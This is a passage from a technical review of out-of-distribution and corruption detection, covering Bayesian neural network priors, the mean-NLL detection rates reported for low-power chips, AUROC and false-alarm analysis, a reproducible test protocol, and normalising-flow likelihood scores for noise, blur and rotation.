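Label-free scores could still detect noise. The unused weights differ between samples, so noise should make the sampled networks disagree and raise the entropy of their average prediction. The HMC network's confidence worked reasonably well as a detection score, at least for new classes. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, its AUROC was 0.857 on CIFAR-100 images and 0.881 on house numbers, compared with 0.853 on both for the ensemble.

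Neither paper measures how well these scores separate noisy pictures from clean ones. There is also some evidence that the uncertainty does not rise by the right amount. At the strongest impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and the strongest pixelation, the small HMC network's confidence matched its accuracy less well than MAP's did. Izmailov and colleagues also argue that a Bayesian network should do more than detect such pictures, and that a good model shouldn't be very uncertain about a picture that is still easy to recognise.

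### Remedies and later results

Their remedy is a different prior for the first layer, called EmpCov:

p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training pixels, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. Σ contributes nothing along directions in which the training pictures never vary, so the prior variance there is only ε. The weights along those directions therefore stay close to 0 in every sample and pass on little noise.

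With this prior, the Bayesian networks became competitive with ensembles on many corruptions, with especially large gains on noise. However, the CIFAR-10 network still did worse than MAP on pictures with altered contrast, and the convolutional network on MNIST needed a second change to the prior, which constrained the sum of each filter's weights. HMC's compute requirements also limited these experiments to small networks.

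*Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) later confirmed the original finding. It trained a sampler that needs less computation than HMC and makes similar predictions. The sampler was competitive on mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but its accuracy fell sharply as the corruption increased, as HMC's did. Ensembles did better than the sampler at every level of corruption.

*Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) changes the inputs instead of the prior. Its method, ShiftMatch, adjusts corrupted test data so that their correlations match those of the training data, without changing the trained weights. With ShiftMatch, HMC networks did better than both EmpCov and plain ensembles. The method also helped ordinary networks and ensembles and worked on ImageNet, so its benefits are not limited to the unused weights of Bayesian networks. If a system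 corrects its inputs this way, a detector meant to report noise probably needs to score the images before the correction.

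## Published detection rates and how to run a comparable test

Two papers on low-power chips state the mean-NLL rule and report how much shifted data it detects. In 2023, Ahmed and colleagues tested it on rotated and noisy Fashion-MNIST images and reported detecting up to 64.34% of the OOD data. In 2024, Ahmed and colleagues repeated both experiments with a new network design and reported detection rates of up to 55.03% for noise and 78.95% for rotation.

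Detection is a side issue in both papers. The 2023 paper is mainly about saving energy and memory, and the 2024 paper is about keeping a network accurate when its memory cells are faulty. The 2023 network restricts its weights to +1 and −1 and draws only a small set of scaling factors at random on each pass. The 2024 network changes the normalisation layers, which normally standardise their inputs and then apply a learned scale and offset. The new design, called inverted normalisation, applies the scale and offset first. Its "affine dropout" randomly replaces the scales with 1 and the offsets with 0, each with probability 0.3, so repeated passes give different answers.

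The 2024 paper claims an improvement of 14.61% over the 2023 result. This is the difference between 78.95% and 64.34%, so it is 14.61 percentage points, or a relative increase of 22.7%. The comparison uses only the better of the two new results, and the 2023 paper does not specify whether its 64.34% came from rotation or noise. If 64.34% was the highest rate across both experiments, the reported rate for rotation rose by at least 14.61 points, while the rate for noise may have fallen by as much as 9.31 points.

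The dataset and the network both appear to have changed between the 2023 and 2024 experiments, although Ahmed and colleagues call the experiments identical. The 2023 results are for Fashion-MNIST, on which they used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. They don't name a dataset in the 2024 plot, and the only image classifier in that paper is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 89.82%. If that is the network they tested on rotated pictures, the 14.61-point difference is between colour photographs on one network and greyscale pictures of clothes on another, and nobody could tell how much of it came from the new normalisation layers.

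### What the papers leave unstated

Neither paper gives a false alarm rate. Both mention the mean NLL on the test data only as an example of a threshold, so the published detection rates may come from a different threshold.

Ahmed and colleagues also leave it unclear which score they used. They call it the NLL, which needs the true label, but they present the detector as usable in a deployed system, where true labels are usually unavailable. They had the labels in their experiments, so the labelled NLL seems more likely than a label-free substitute.

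The detection rate of 64.34% is probably a share of pictures. It can't be the share of steps at which the mean NLL exceeded the threshold, because with twelve steps that share would be a multiple of 8.33%, and none of the three published rates is.

The words "up to" are the most ambiguous. The rates may be the highest over the twelve severities, in which case 78.95% probably describes pictures rotated by 84 degrees. They could also be the highest over several runs or over simulated chips. The 2024 paper used 100 simulated chips for each test of hardware faults. If detection rose linearly from 10% for upright pictures to 78.95% at 84 degrees, the average over the twelve steps would be 47%.

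### How much the classifier's mistakes could contribute

With a threshold below ln 2 (0.693), the labelled NLL flags every misclassified picture. Both networks in the papers by Ahmed and colleagues probably had a mean NLL below 0.693. Bergna and colleagues report a mean NLL of 0.39 for an ordinary network with 85.9% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, and Ray reports 0.38 for one with 87.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ahmed and colleagues' networks were more accurate than either. However, accuracy alone does not determine mean NLL. Ray also tested a network trained to output how much evidence it has for each class, and its mean NLL was 0.80 at 82.0% accuracy.

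If the threshold was below 0.693, misclassified pictures alone would produce the 2023 rate of 64.34% at an accuracy of 35.66%, and the 2024 rate of 78.95% at an accuracy of 21.05%. Falls of this size are realistic, since the accuracy of Quintino Palhares and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier dropped to 35% on rotated pictures. At that accuracy, a labelled detector flags the 65% of pictures that are misclassified and needs to flag only 40% of the correctly classified ones to reach 78.95%.

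The 2024 network could therefore have reached a higher detection rate by being less accurate on rotated pictures. Both papers plot accuracy at every step, but readers cannot compare a detection rate with the error rate without knowing which step the detection rate belongs to.

AUROC does not remove the problem when the score uses labels. Consider a detector that ignores the probabilities and gives each picture a score of 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its AUROC is

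(1 + e − e₀) / 2

where e is the error rate on shifted pictures and e₀ the error rate on upright ones. With error rates of 65% and 10%, this is 0.775. A labelled NLL with an AUROC of 0.80 would then have gained very little from the probabilities.

The likelihood ratio gives a more general reason to be wary of labelled scores. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the best possible detection score is the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x). By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other score computed from the picture achieves a higher detection rate at any given false alarm rate. Under covariate shift, including the label would not help this ideal detector. The joint density of a picture and its label is p(x) p(y | x), and p(y | x) cancels from the ratio because it is the same for upright and rotated pictures. So if the labelled NLL beats the entropy in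 a rotation test, its advantage comes from using the label to expose mistakes that the entropy does not reflect, which an operator without labels cannot do.

### Filling in the false alarm rate

A simple model shows how much the missing false alarm rate matters. Assume that the scores of upright and shifted pictures both follow normal distributions with the same variance. If the detection rate is D and the false alarm rate is F, the two means are

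d = Φ⁻¹(D) − Φ⁻¹(F)

standard deviations apart, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and the AUROC is Φ(d/√2). For D = 78.95% and F = 50%, d is 0.80 and the AUROC is 0.72. For F = 10%, d is 2.09 and the AUROC is 0.93. The same calculation for all three published rates gives:

| Published detection rate | AUROC if F = 10% | F = 20% | F = 30% | F = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55.03% (noise, 2024) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
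| 64.34% (2023) | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 78.95% (rotation, 2024) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

The noise result could come from a fairly good detector or from one that is barely better than chance. For the rotation result, FPR95 would be 33% in the first column and 80% in the last.

Real NLLs are not normally distributed, but the model still works if their logarithms are, because taking logarithms does not change the order of the scores. The mean threshold can then produce any false alarm rate in the table, depending on the standard deviation of the logarithms. It flags 10% of upright pictures if that standard deviation is 2.56, and nearly 50% if it is very small.

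The first column is close to the best case for the 2024 detector. If its network was the ResNet-18, it misclassified 10.18% of upright pictures, and a labelled threshold below 0.693 would flag all of those errors.

A higher false alarm rate could also account for the whole improvement. Under the same model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 catches 64.34% of shifted pictures when it wrongly flags 20% of upright pictures. Lowering its threshold until it flags 34% of upright pictures raises the detection rate to 78.95%.

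Even in the favourable case, most flags are wrong when shifted pictures are rare. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are shifted, a detector that catches 79 of them with a 10% false alarm rate also raises 990 false flags, so only 7.4% of its 1,069 flags are right. If the false alarm rate is 50%, that share falls to 1.6%. Raising the better detector's threshold until its false alarm rate is 1% would make 29% of its flags right, but it would then catch only about 40 of the 100 shifted pictures.

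*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) describes the same problem in surveillance video. At thresholds where they caught 90% of anomalous frames, the audited detectors raised a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour, or about 89% of all frames at ten frames a second. When the researchers trained and tested on the same collection of videos, the median was still 26,406.

### What AUROC hides about a fixed threshold

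Publishing the AUROC would have made the two papers by Ahmed and colleagues easier to compare, but it would not have shown how well the mean threshold works. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a change of scale can move the mean, and therefore the threshold, without affecting the AUROC.

In the earlier example with five upright and five rotated pictures, the mean threshold of 0.40 gave a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and the AUROC was 0.86. Replacing each NLL with 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class, keeps the pictures in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.86. But the mean for the upright pictures becomes 0.245, which corresponds to an NLL of 0.28. The rule then flags all five rotated pictures and two upright ones, which raises the detection rate to 100% and the false alarm rate to 40%.

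AUROC can also make a detector look more dependable than it is at one threshold. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, applied ODIN to a CIFAR-10 classifier with a single threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary images:

| Outside images | AUROC | Missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.1% | 4.3% |
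| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 97.9% | 11.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.9% | 50.9% |

The detector missed half of the house numbers despite an AUROC of 89.9%. Choosing the threshold with a separate set of outside images, CIFAR-100, reduced the share missed to 17.0% but raised the false alarm rate to 19.6%.

They object to the common practice of choosing a new threshold for each test set, because a deployed system has to use one threshold for every input. In a rotation test, this means using the same threshold at 7 degrees as at 84. FPR95 with ID as the positive class does this, since its threshold depends only on upright pictures. The opposite convention sets the threshold to catch 95% of the rotated pictures, so the threshold would change with every angle.

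Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also propose a measure called the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It averages the false alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds from 0 to 1, then takes the mean of the two averages. A lower AUTC is better, and a detector scores well if a wide range of thresholds would work. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN had a higher AUROC than another detector, SNGP (99.1% against 97.4%), but a worse AUTC (33.6% against 26.4%).

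AUTC is hard to apply to the NLL, however, because it requires scores between 0 and 1 and the NLL has no upper limit. A researcher could rescale the NLL to fit that range in many ways, but as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge, rescaling the scores changes the AUTC. Plotting the false alarm and miss rates against the threshold, as they also do, gives the same information without rescaling.

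### A test that others could repeat

The following protocol uses Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, but it would work for other image datasets too.

1. Decide what a flag should achieve. To find altered pictures, count every rotated picture as a target. To find wrong answers, count only the misclassified ones. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) uses the same AUROC formula for both tasks and changes only which pictures count as targets, so reporting both costs almost nothing.

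2. Split the data three ways. Train on 50,000 pictures, keep 10,000 for setting thresholds, and use the standard test set only for measurement. Decisions about when to stop training, which temperature to use and how many passes to run should also rely on the first 50,000.

3. Fix the thresholds before making any shifted pictures. For each score, compute the mean and the 95th percentile on the second set and publish both values. The mean threshold allows a comparison with the papers by Ahmed and colleagues, and the percentile gives a false alarm rate near 5%. With 10,000 pictures, the actual rate should usually be within half a percentage point of the target. For a firmer guarantee, *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) adjusts the thresholds so that the false alarm limit holds with high probability for the particular held-out set in use.

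4. Make the shifted pictures from the test set. Rotate all 10,000 by each of the twelve angles, and add each level of noise to all 10,000 upright ones. Every severity then contains the same objects, so a difference between two steps cannot come from a difference in the pictures. Publish the interpolation method, the treatment of the corners, the noise distribution, the pixel scale and any clipping.

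5. Compute the labelled NLL, the entropy and the largest-probability score from the same passes. The labelled score allows a comparison with earlier work, and the other two show what an operator could achieve.

6. Report the results separately for each severity. Give the accuracy, the detection rate at both thresholds, the AUROC and FPR95, and state which class is positive. Measure the false alarm rate on the upright test pictures. It also helps to give the flag rates for correct and incorrect answers separately.

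7. Train at least five networks from different random starting points and give an interval for each result. If the results are roughly normally distributed, a 95% interval extends 1.24 standard deviations either side of the mean with five networks and 2.48 with three. Competing designs should share the same data splits and shifted pictures.

8. Include simple baselines. One is the classifier's error rate at each severity. Another is the largest softmax probability of one ordinary network, with and without temperature scaling. A third could ignore the classifier and measure the pixels directly, for instance the correlation between neighbouring pixels or the number of black pixels in the corners. If that works as well as the NLL, the detector may be reacting to traces of the editing software.

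The number of networks in step 7 matters more than the number of pictures. With 10,000 pictures, sampling error on a detection rate of 78.95% is about 0.8 percentage points either way, but retraining the same design can change the result much more. Margaryan and Hamelryck trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits three times and measured how well its entropy detected pictures of clothing. The AUROC averaged 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A 95% interval for the mean runs from about 0.49 to 0.76, so three networks are too few to show that this detector beats guessing.

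As a further safeguard for small test sets, Novello and colleagues suggest replacing the measured false alarm rates with deliberately cautious estimates before computing AUROC and FPR95. The results are less likely to overstate the detector's performance, though they are not necessarily closer to the true values.

### How tests from 2025 and 2026 compare

No recent study covers all of these steps, but most do better on at least one than the two papers by Ahmed and colleagues. Earlier work also reported a rate for each severity. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) plotted the share of images flagged, averaged over five networks, against the percentage of pixels turned black or white.

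Many papers that rotate images do not test how well the rotated images can be detected. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) plots the mean NLL, with standard deviations, of handwritten digits rotated from 0 to 90 degrees, and treats a low NLL as good. Bergna and colleagues conclude from similar plots that their model correctly identifies heavily rotated inputs as OOD, but they set no threshold and report no detection rate for rotation. Their AUROCs come from a different test, which uses digits as OOD inputs for a clothing classifier and clothes as OOD inputs for a digit classifier.

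That test does show why label-free scores need their own detection results, since two networks with similar NLLs can differ in how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. On Fashion-MNIST, the faster version of the method had a mean NLL of 0.390, against 0.392 for the original network. But using entropy to detect digits gave an AUROC of 0.941 for the faster version and 0.846 for the original.

Ray's 2026 study used 45,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10 and compared many detectors on the same data. The proposed detector had an advantage because part of it was trained on 5,000 SVHN images and 2,000 images of pure noise, and two of the three test sets contained other images of the same kinds. Its AUROC of 1.00 on noise is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar shifts. The SVHN training images seem to have mattered less, since a version trained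 without them reached 0.922 on SVHN, slightly above the default version's 0.916.

The study's main finding is that CenterLoss, a training method that pulls pictures of the same class closer together inside the network, harms detection. The evidence is an average AUROC of 0.937 with CenterLoss and 0.948 without it, each from one random seed. Five runs with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.0085. If runs without it vary as much, a gap this small could easily arise by chance.

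Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, handle chance differences more carefully. They rank the detectors over many combinations of datasets and training methods, then use statistical tests to find the groups that are indistinguishable from the best detector. They also sort the out-of-distribution datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training images. For convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near datasets, while scores based on the geometry of the network's internal features became more competitive on far ones. The best detector for inputs rotated by 14 degrees may therefore differ from the best one for inputs rotated by 84 degrees.

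Grouping by dataset can still hide differences in severity. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports AUROC and FPR95 for covariate shift and separates near from far shifts. But it classes all of ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photographs, as a far shift, even though the corruptions come in five strengths and the weakest can be mild.

Other tests measure how quickly a detector notices a lasting change. In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026), the detectors received up to 50 clean CIFAR-10 images, then 5,000 corrupted ones. The researchers used different original images for the two parts, gave every method the same entropy scores, and reported results separately for each of the five severities. This design suits cases such as a camera knocked out of position, where missing the first few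 pictures may be acceptable. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors for AI systems that learn by trial and error, found that a detector could separate normal from abnormal scores well and still be slow to cross its alarm threshold. It recommends deciding in advance whether ranking, false alarms or speed matters most.

The closest match to the protocol is the CIFAR-10-C test by Margaryan and Hamelryck. Besides measuring detection with the entropy, they repeated the experiment with three seeds and set the FPR95 threshold from ordinary pictures alone. At the strongest corruption, one of their classifiers had an AUROC of 0.78 and an FPR95 of 57%. (Their main table labels the 57% an average over all severities, but the appendix gives the same figure for the strongest alone, which fits the AUROC better.)

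An FPR95 of 57% means that the detector caught 43% of the corrupted pictures at a false alarm rate of 5%. Ahmed and colleagues reported a higher detection rate for rotation, 78.95%, but their detector could still be worse. If its false alarm rate was 50%, its AUROC would be about 0.72 under the normal model, lower than the first detector's 0.78.

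## Scoring the input itself: noise, blur and rotation under generative models

When a classifier confidently calls a rotated boot a bag, its label-free scores can look normal. A detector can avoid this problem by ignoring the classifier and scoring the picture itself. Bishop's older method, which needs no labels, fits a generative model to the training pictures and flags a picture when its input NLL, −ln p(x), is high under that model.

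On photographs, this score detects added noise almost perfectly. But it rates most blurred pictures as more normal than clean ones, which matters for rotation because rotating a picture usually blurs it.

### How a flow computes the density

A normalising flow is a reversible network f that turns a picture x into a list of numbers z of the same length. Training adjusts f so that the training pictures become lists that look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The log-density of a picture is then

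ln p(x) = ln p_z(f(x)) + ln |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log-density of z under the normal distribution. The second measures how much f stretches the space around x. If f doubles the volume of a small region, the density there doubles too. A continuous flow moves x to z along a smooth path and adds up the stretching on the way. Diffusion models can use a similar calculation, while a variational autoencoder gives only a lower bound on ln p(x).

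A density can exceed 1, so the input NLL can be negative, unlike the labelled NLL. Papers often divide the input NLL by the number of pixel values and express it in bits per dimension. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so one bit per dimension is a total of about 2,129 nats.

### House numbers that look likelier than the training data

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether deep generative models give unfamiliar pictures a low density. They trained Glow, a widely used flow, on CIFAR-10 and scored the SVHN house numbers. The average NLL was 3.46 bits per dimension on the CIFAR-10 test pictures and 2.39 on the house numbers, so Glow gave the unfamiliar pictures a higher density, by about 2,290 nats per picture. A detector that flags high input NLLs would accept house numbers more readily than the animals and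 vehicles in its own training classes.

The same thing happened when they trained Glow on Fashion-MNIST and tested it on handwritten digits (2.96 bits for clothes, 1.83 for digits). A variational autoencoder and PixelCNN, which predicts pixels one at a time, also assigned higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images. The effect was not symmetric, since a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Averaging the likelihoods of five flows barely changed the result.

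Nalisnick and colleagues explain the higher likelihood of house numbers by the spread of their pixel values. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less, so they lie inside the region that the CIFAR-10 pictures cover. For a restricted type of flow, in which the stretching term is the same for every picture, they showed that a smaller variance should raise the average likelihood. As a check, they made pictures greyer by moving their pixels towards the middle value, and the likelihood rose. Pictures of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

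### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

A much simpler model behaves the same way. Suppose each of the D = 3,072 values in a picture is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The input NLL is then

−ln p(x) = (D/2) ln 2π + ½ Σᵢ xᵢ²

The sum of squares has mean D and variance 2D, so the NLL has a mean of 4,359 nats and a standard deviation of √(D/2), or about 39 nats. The all-zeros input has the highest density, and its NLL is D/2 = 1,536 nats below the mean. But ordinary draws look nothing like it, because their 3,072 squares almost always sum to roughly 3,072.

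| Input | Average change in NLL (nats) | Flagged if too high | Flagged if too far from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | −1,536 | no | yes |
| Ordinary draw with every value halved | −1,152 | no | yes |
| Ordinary draw plus noise of standard deviation 0.5 | +384 | yes | yes |
| Every value equal to 1 | 0 | no | no |
| Ordinary draw rotated by 90° | 0 | rarely | rarely |
| Ordinary draw rotated with bilinear interpolation | −853 | no | yes |

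The noise adds 0.25 to the variance of each value, which raises the expected NLL by 0.25 × 1,536 = 384 nats, or nearly ten standard deviations.

Any rotation of the vector x about the origin leaves the sum of squares, and therefore the NLL, unchanged. Turning the picture by 90 degrees is one such rotation because it only rearranges the pixels. No other score could detect the turn in this model either, because the turned pictures have the same distribution as the originals. Real photographs have a usual way up, so missing a quarter turn in them would be a failure.

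For most other rotation angles, bilinear interpolation leaves only 4/9 of the variance of independent pixels, so the expected NLL falls by 5/9 of 1,536, or 853 nats, if we ignore the corners. A detector that flags only high NLLs would then flag fewer rotated pictures than upright ones.

### Flagging scores on both sides of the mean

The natural remedy is to flag an input whose NLL is unusually low as well as one whose NLL is unusually high. Information theory has a name for what remains. The typical set of a distribution contains the inputs whose NLL is close to the expected NLL, which is the distribution's entropy H. Almost all random draws fall in this set when the dimension is large and the values are independent. In 2019, Nalisnick and three co-authors of the 2018 paper turned the idea into a test. Its version for single pictures uses the score

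|−ln p(x) − H|

where H is estimated by the mean NLL on in-distribution data. The mean threshold uses an average of this kind as the upper limit of what it accepts, while typicality uses it as the centre. In the Gaussian model, accepting NLLs within 77 nats of the mean gives a false alarm rate of 5%.

Typicality still reduces the image to one number. An input whose values all equal 1 has exactly the mean NLL, so it gets the best possible typicality score even though it is flat.

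The test also fails when the NLLs of ordinary and unfamiliar pictures overlap. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a continuous flow on CIFAR-10. Typicality raised the AUROC from 0.105 to 0.790 on house numbers, whose NLLs were consistently lower than CIFAR-10's, but lowered it from 0.496 to 0.421 on CelebA's celebrity photographs.

One would expect a result below 0.5 if the unfamiliar NLLs have the same centre as the ordinary ones but less spread. If both are normally distributed around H, the AUROC of typicality is (2/π) arctan r, where r is the standard deviation of the unfamiliar NLLs divided by that of the ordinary ones. A ratio of 0.78 would give 0.421.

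When Bomatter and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 with house numbers, the pictures that typicality ranked as most unusual were mostly CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds, which have very low NLLs. CIFAR-10's NLLs vary so widely that some of its own pictures lie further from the mean than the house numbers do.

### Noise, blur and contrast on CIFAR-10-C

Two studies measured these scores on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, trained Glow on clean CIFAR-10 and reported results at each severity. They also tested how steeply the log-likelihood changes when the pixels change. They call this gradient norm "typicality", but it is a different score from the distance to the mean NLL. Their combined score adds the distances of the likelihood and the gradient norm from their usual values,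 each measured in standard deviations. These are the AUROCs in per cent:

| Corruption | Score | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Input NLL | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | Gradient norm | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise | Combined | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gaussian blur | Input NLL | 44.3 | 21.3 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 5.2 |
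| Gaussian blur | Gradient norm | 55.4 | 65.1 | 71.1 | 76.5 | 85.5 |
| Gaussian blur | Combined | 48.7 | 52.7 | 60.8 | 69.2 | 82.0 |
| Altered contrast | Input NLL | 39.2 | 20.9 | 14.9 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| Altered contrast | Gradient norm | 60.4 | 66.1 | 71.5 | 77.7 | 91.2 |
| Altered contrast | Combined | 49.6 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 74.0 | 91.0 |

At the highest severity, a blurred picture had a higher NLL than a clean one in only 5.2% of pairs. Under the equal-variance normal model used earlier for published detection rates, a threshold at the mean clean NLL, which flags half of the clean pictures, would flag about 1% of these blurred ones. Reversing the sign of the NLL would separate the two groups with an AUROC of 94.8%, but the reversed score would miss all the noisy pictures. A designer who does not know which corruption to expect cannot choose the sign in advance.

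The average over all corruptions therefore depends heavily on how many of them are kinds of noise. Glow's NLL averaged about 58% on CIFAR-10-C but only 36% on a corrupted set of ImageNet photographs with a smaller share of noise. (The CIFAR-10-C table prints an average of 57.7%, but its five severity columns average 58.6%.)

Bomatter and colleagues repeated the test with their continuous flow, pooling the five severities. They also tested their own method, Signal in the Noise (SITN). Some of the AUROCs were:

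| Corruption | Input NLL | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Impulse noise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Motion blur | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Zoom blur | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Glass blur | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Altered contrast | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Fog | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
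| JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The two studies agree closely. Pooling equally large severity groups gives the same AUROC as averaging their separate AUROCs. The averages for Glow's NLL are 0.19 for Gaussian blur and 0.17 for contrast, compared with 0.20 and 0.19 here, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one flow. Glass blur is an exception, probably because it also shuffles nearby pixels, which adds jagged detail.

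A generative model can also detect blur without using its likelihood. Viviers and colleagues added noise to each image, had a diffusion model remove it, and measured how much the result differed from the original. In one version, the AUROC for Gaussian blur rose from 50.7% at the lowest severity to 98.8% at the highest. On Gaussian noise, that version's AUROC was 53.7% to 73.5%, much lower than the NLL's, and on altered contrast it was close to chance.

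### Testing each value of the latent list

SITN uses more of what the flow computes. If the model is good, the 3,072 values in z for an ordinary picture should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so a single picture provides a whole sample to test.

SITN runs two tests. The first uses the Anderson-Darling statistic to compare the sorted values with a normal distribution, so it would reject the list in which every value is 1. The second looks for regular patterns in the order of the values. It splits the list into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their power by the mean power. This ratio is about 1 for independent values and higher when some frequencies dominate. SITN converts each result into its quantile among held-out scores and takes the larger.

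SITN separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.946, but from faces with an AUROC of only 0.671. It was slightly worse than the plain NLL at detecting Gaussian noise. Some ordinary pictures with large plain backgrounds also get high scores, because the flow leaves traces of the background in z.

Bomatter and colleagues prove a loose upper bound on the false alarm rate. With 5,000 held-out pictures and a target of 5%, the bound is 19.6% at 95% confidence, though the measured rates were much closer to the target. A designer could also build the score from half of the held-out pictures and apply the conformal rule to the other half, which guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5% on average.

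### Why removing detail lowers the score

A slightly richer Gaussian model shows why noise and blur have opposite effects. Describe each picture as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine texture, and suppose that the strength of wave k is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance Sₖ. Each wave then adds ½ nat to the expected NLL (apart from a constant), however large or small its variance is. Blur multiplies wave k by some factor hₖ between 0 and 1, which lowers the expected NLL by

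½ Σₖ (1 − hₖ²)

Independent noise with variance s² raises it by

½ Σₖ s²/Sₖ

In photographs, fine texture has a small variance, so even weak noise makes s²/Sₖ large. Suppose half of the 3,072 waves have a standard deviation of 0.02. Blur that removes them entirely lowers the expected NLL by 768 nats, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 raises it by at least 3,072. This fits the CIFAR-10-C results, where noise was obvious at the lowest severity and the effect of blur grew gradually.

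The first formula also predicts that removing broad waves should lower the NLL as much as removing the same number of fine ones. Brain recordings can be used to check this. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a continuous flow on two-second segments of electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The recordings covered frequencies from 1 to 50 Hz. Bomatter and Gouk then filtered out slow or fast waves, or resampled the signal at a higher rate. When a resampled signal is treated as if it had the original rate, it is stretched out in time and lacks its fastest frequencies.

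The table below sorts their AUROCs by the approximate share of the frequency range that each change empties, calculated as if every filter had a sharp cut-off:

| Change | Share emptied | Input NLL | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove below 2 Hz | 2% | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.604 |
| Remove below 4 Hz | 6% | 0.445 | 0.510 | 0.749 |
| Remove above 45 Hz | 10% | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.822 |
| Remove below 8 Hz | 14% | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.872 |
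| Resample at 125 Hz | 20% | 0.369 | 0.559 | 0.947 |
| Resample at 150 Hz | 34% | 0.275 | 0.646 | 0.981 |
| Remove above 30 Hz | 41% | 0.246 | 0.649 | 0.986 |
| Resample at 200 Hz | 51% | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| Remove above 15 Hz | 71% | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.990 |

The AUROC of the NLL falls almost steadily as the share rises, whether the missing waves are slow or fast. Typicality corrects the direction but stays close to chance until the change is large. Completely flat recordings had the highest likelihoods, as constant pictures did for Glow.

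The EEG study also measured how much a detector helped a classifier that separates normal recordings from abnormal ones. The classifier's accuracy was 80.5% on ordinary segments and 67.5% on an equal mix of ordinary segments and segments resampled at 200 Hz, which implies about 54.5% on the resampled ones. The classifier's largest probability did not reveal the problem, with an AUROC of 0.383. Rejecting segments by SITN kept 49.5% of the mix, and accuracy on those segments was 80.7%. On ordinary segments alone, the largest probability was better than SITN at identifying wrong answers.

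### Correcting for simple pictures

Since flows favour simple pictures, Joan Serrà and colleagues proposed in 2019 to subtract a measure of complexity from the score:

−log p(x) − L(x)

Here L(x) is the size of the picture after compression, for example as a PNG file, in the same units as the first term. A plain picture has a low NLL but also a small file, so the correction removes some of its advantage. Bomatter and colleagues tested it across datasets:

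| Training pictures | Outside pictures | AUROC, input NLL | AUROC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.615 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.999 | 0.884 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.077 |

The correction helped both detectors trained on CIFAR-10 and harmed the other four. In the fifth row, the faces had correctly scored as more normal than the CIFAR-10 pictures, and the correction reversed that order.

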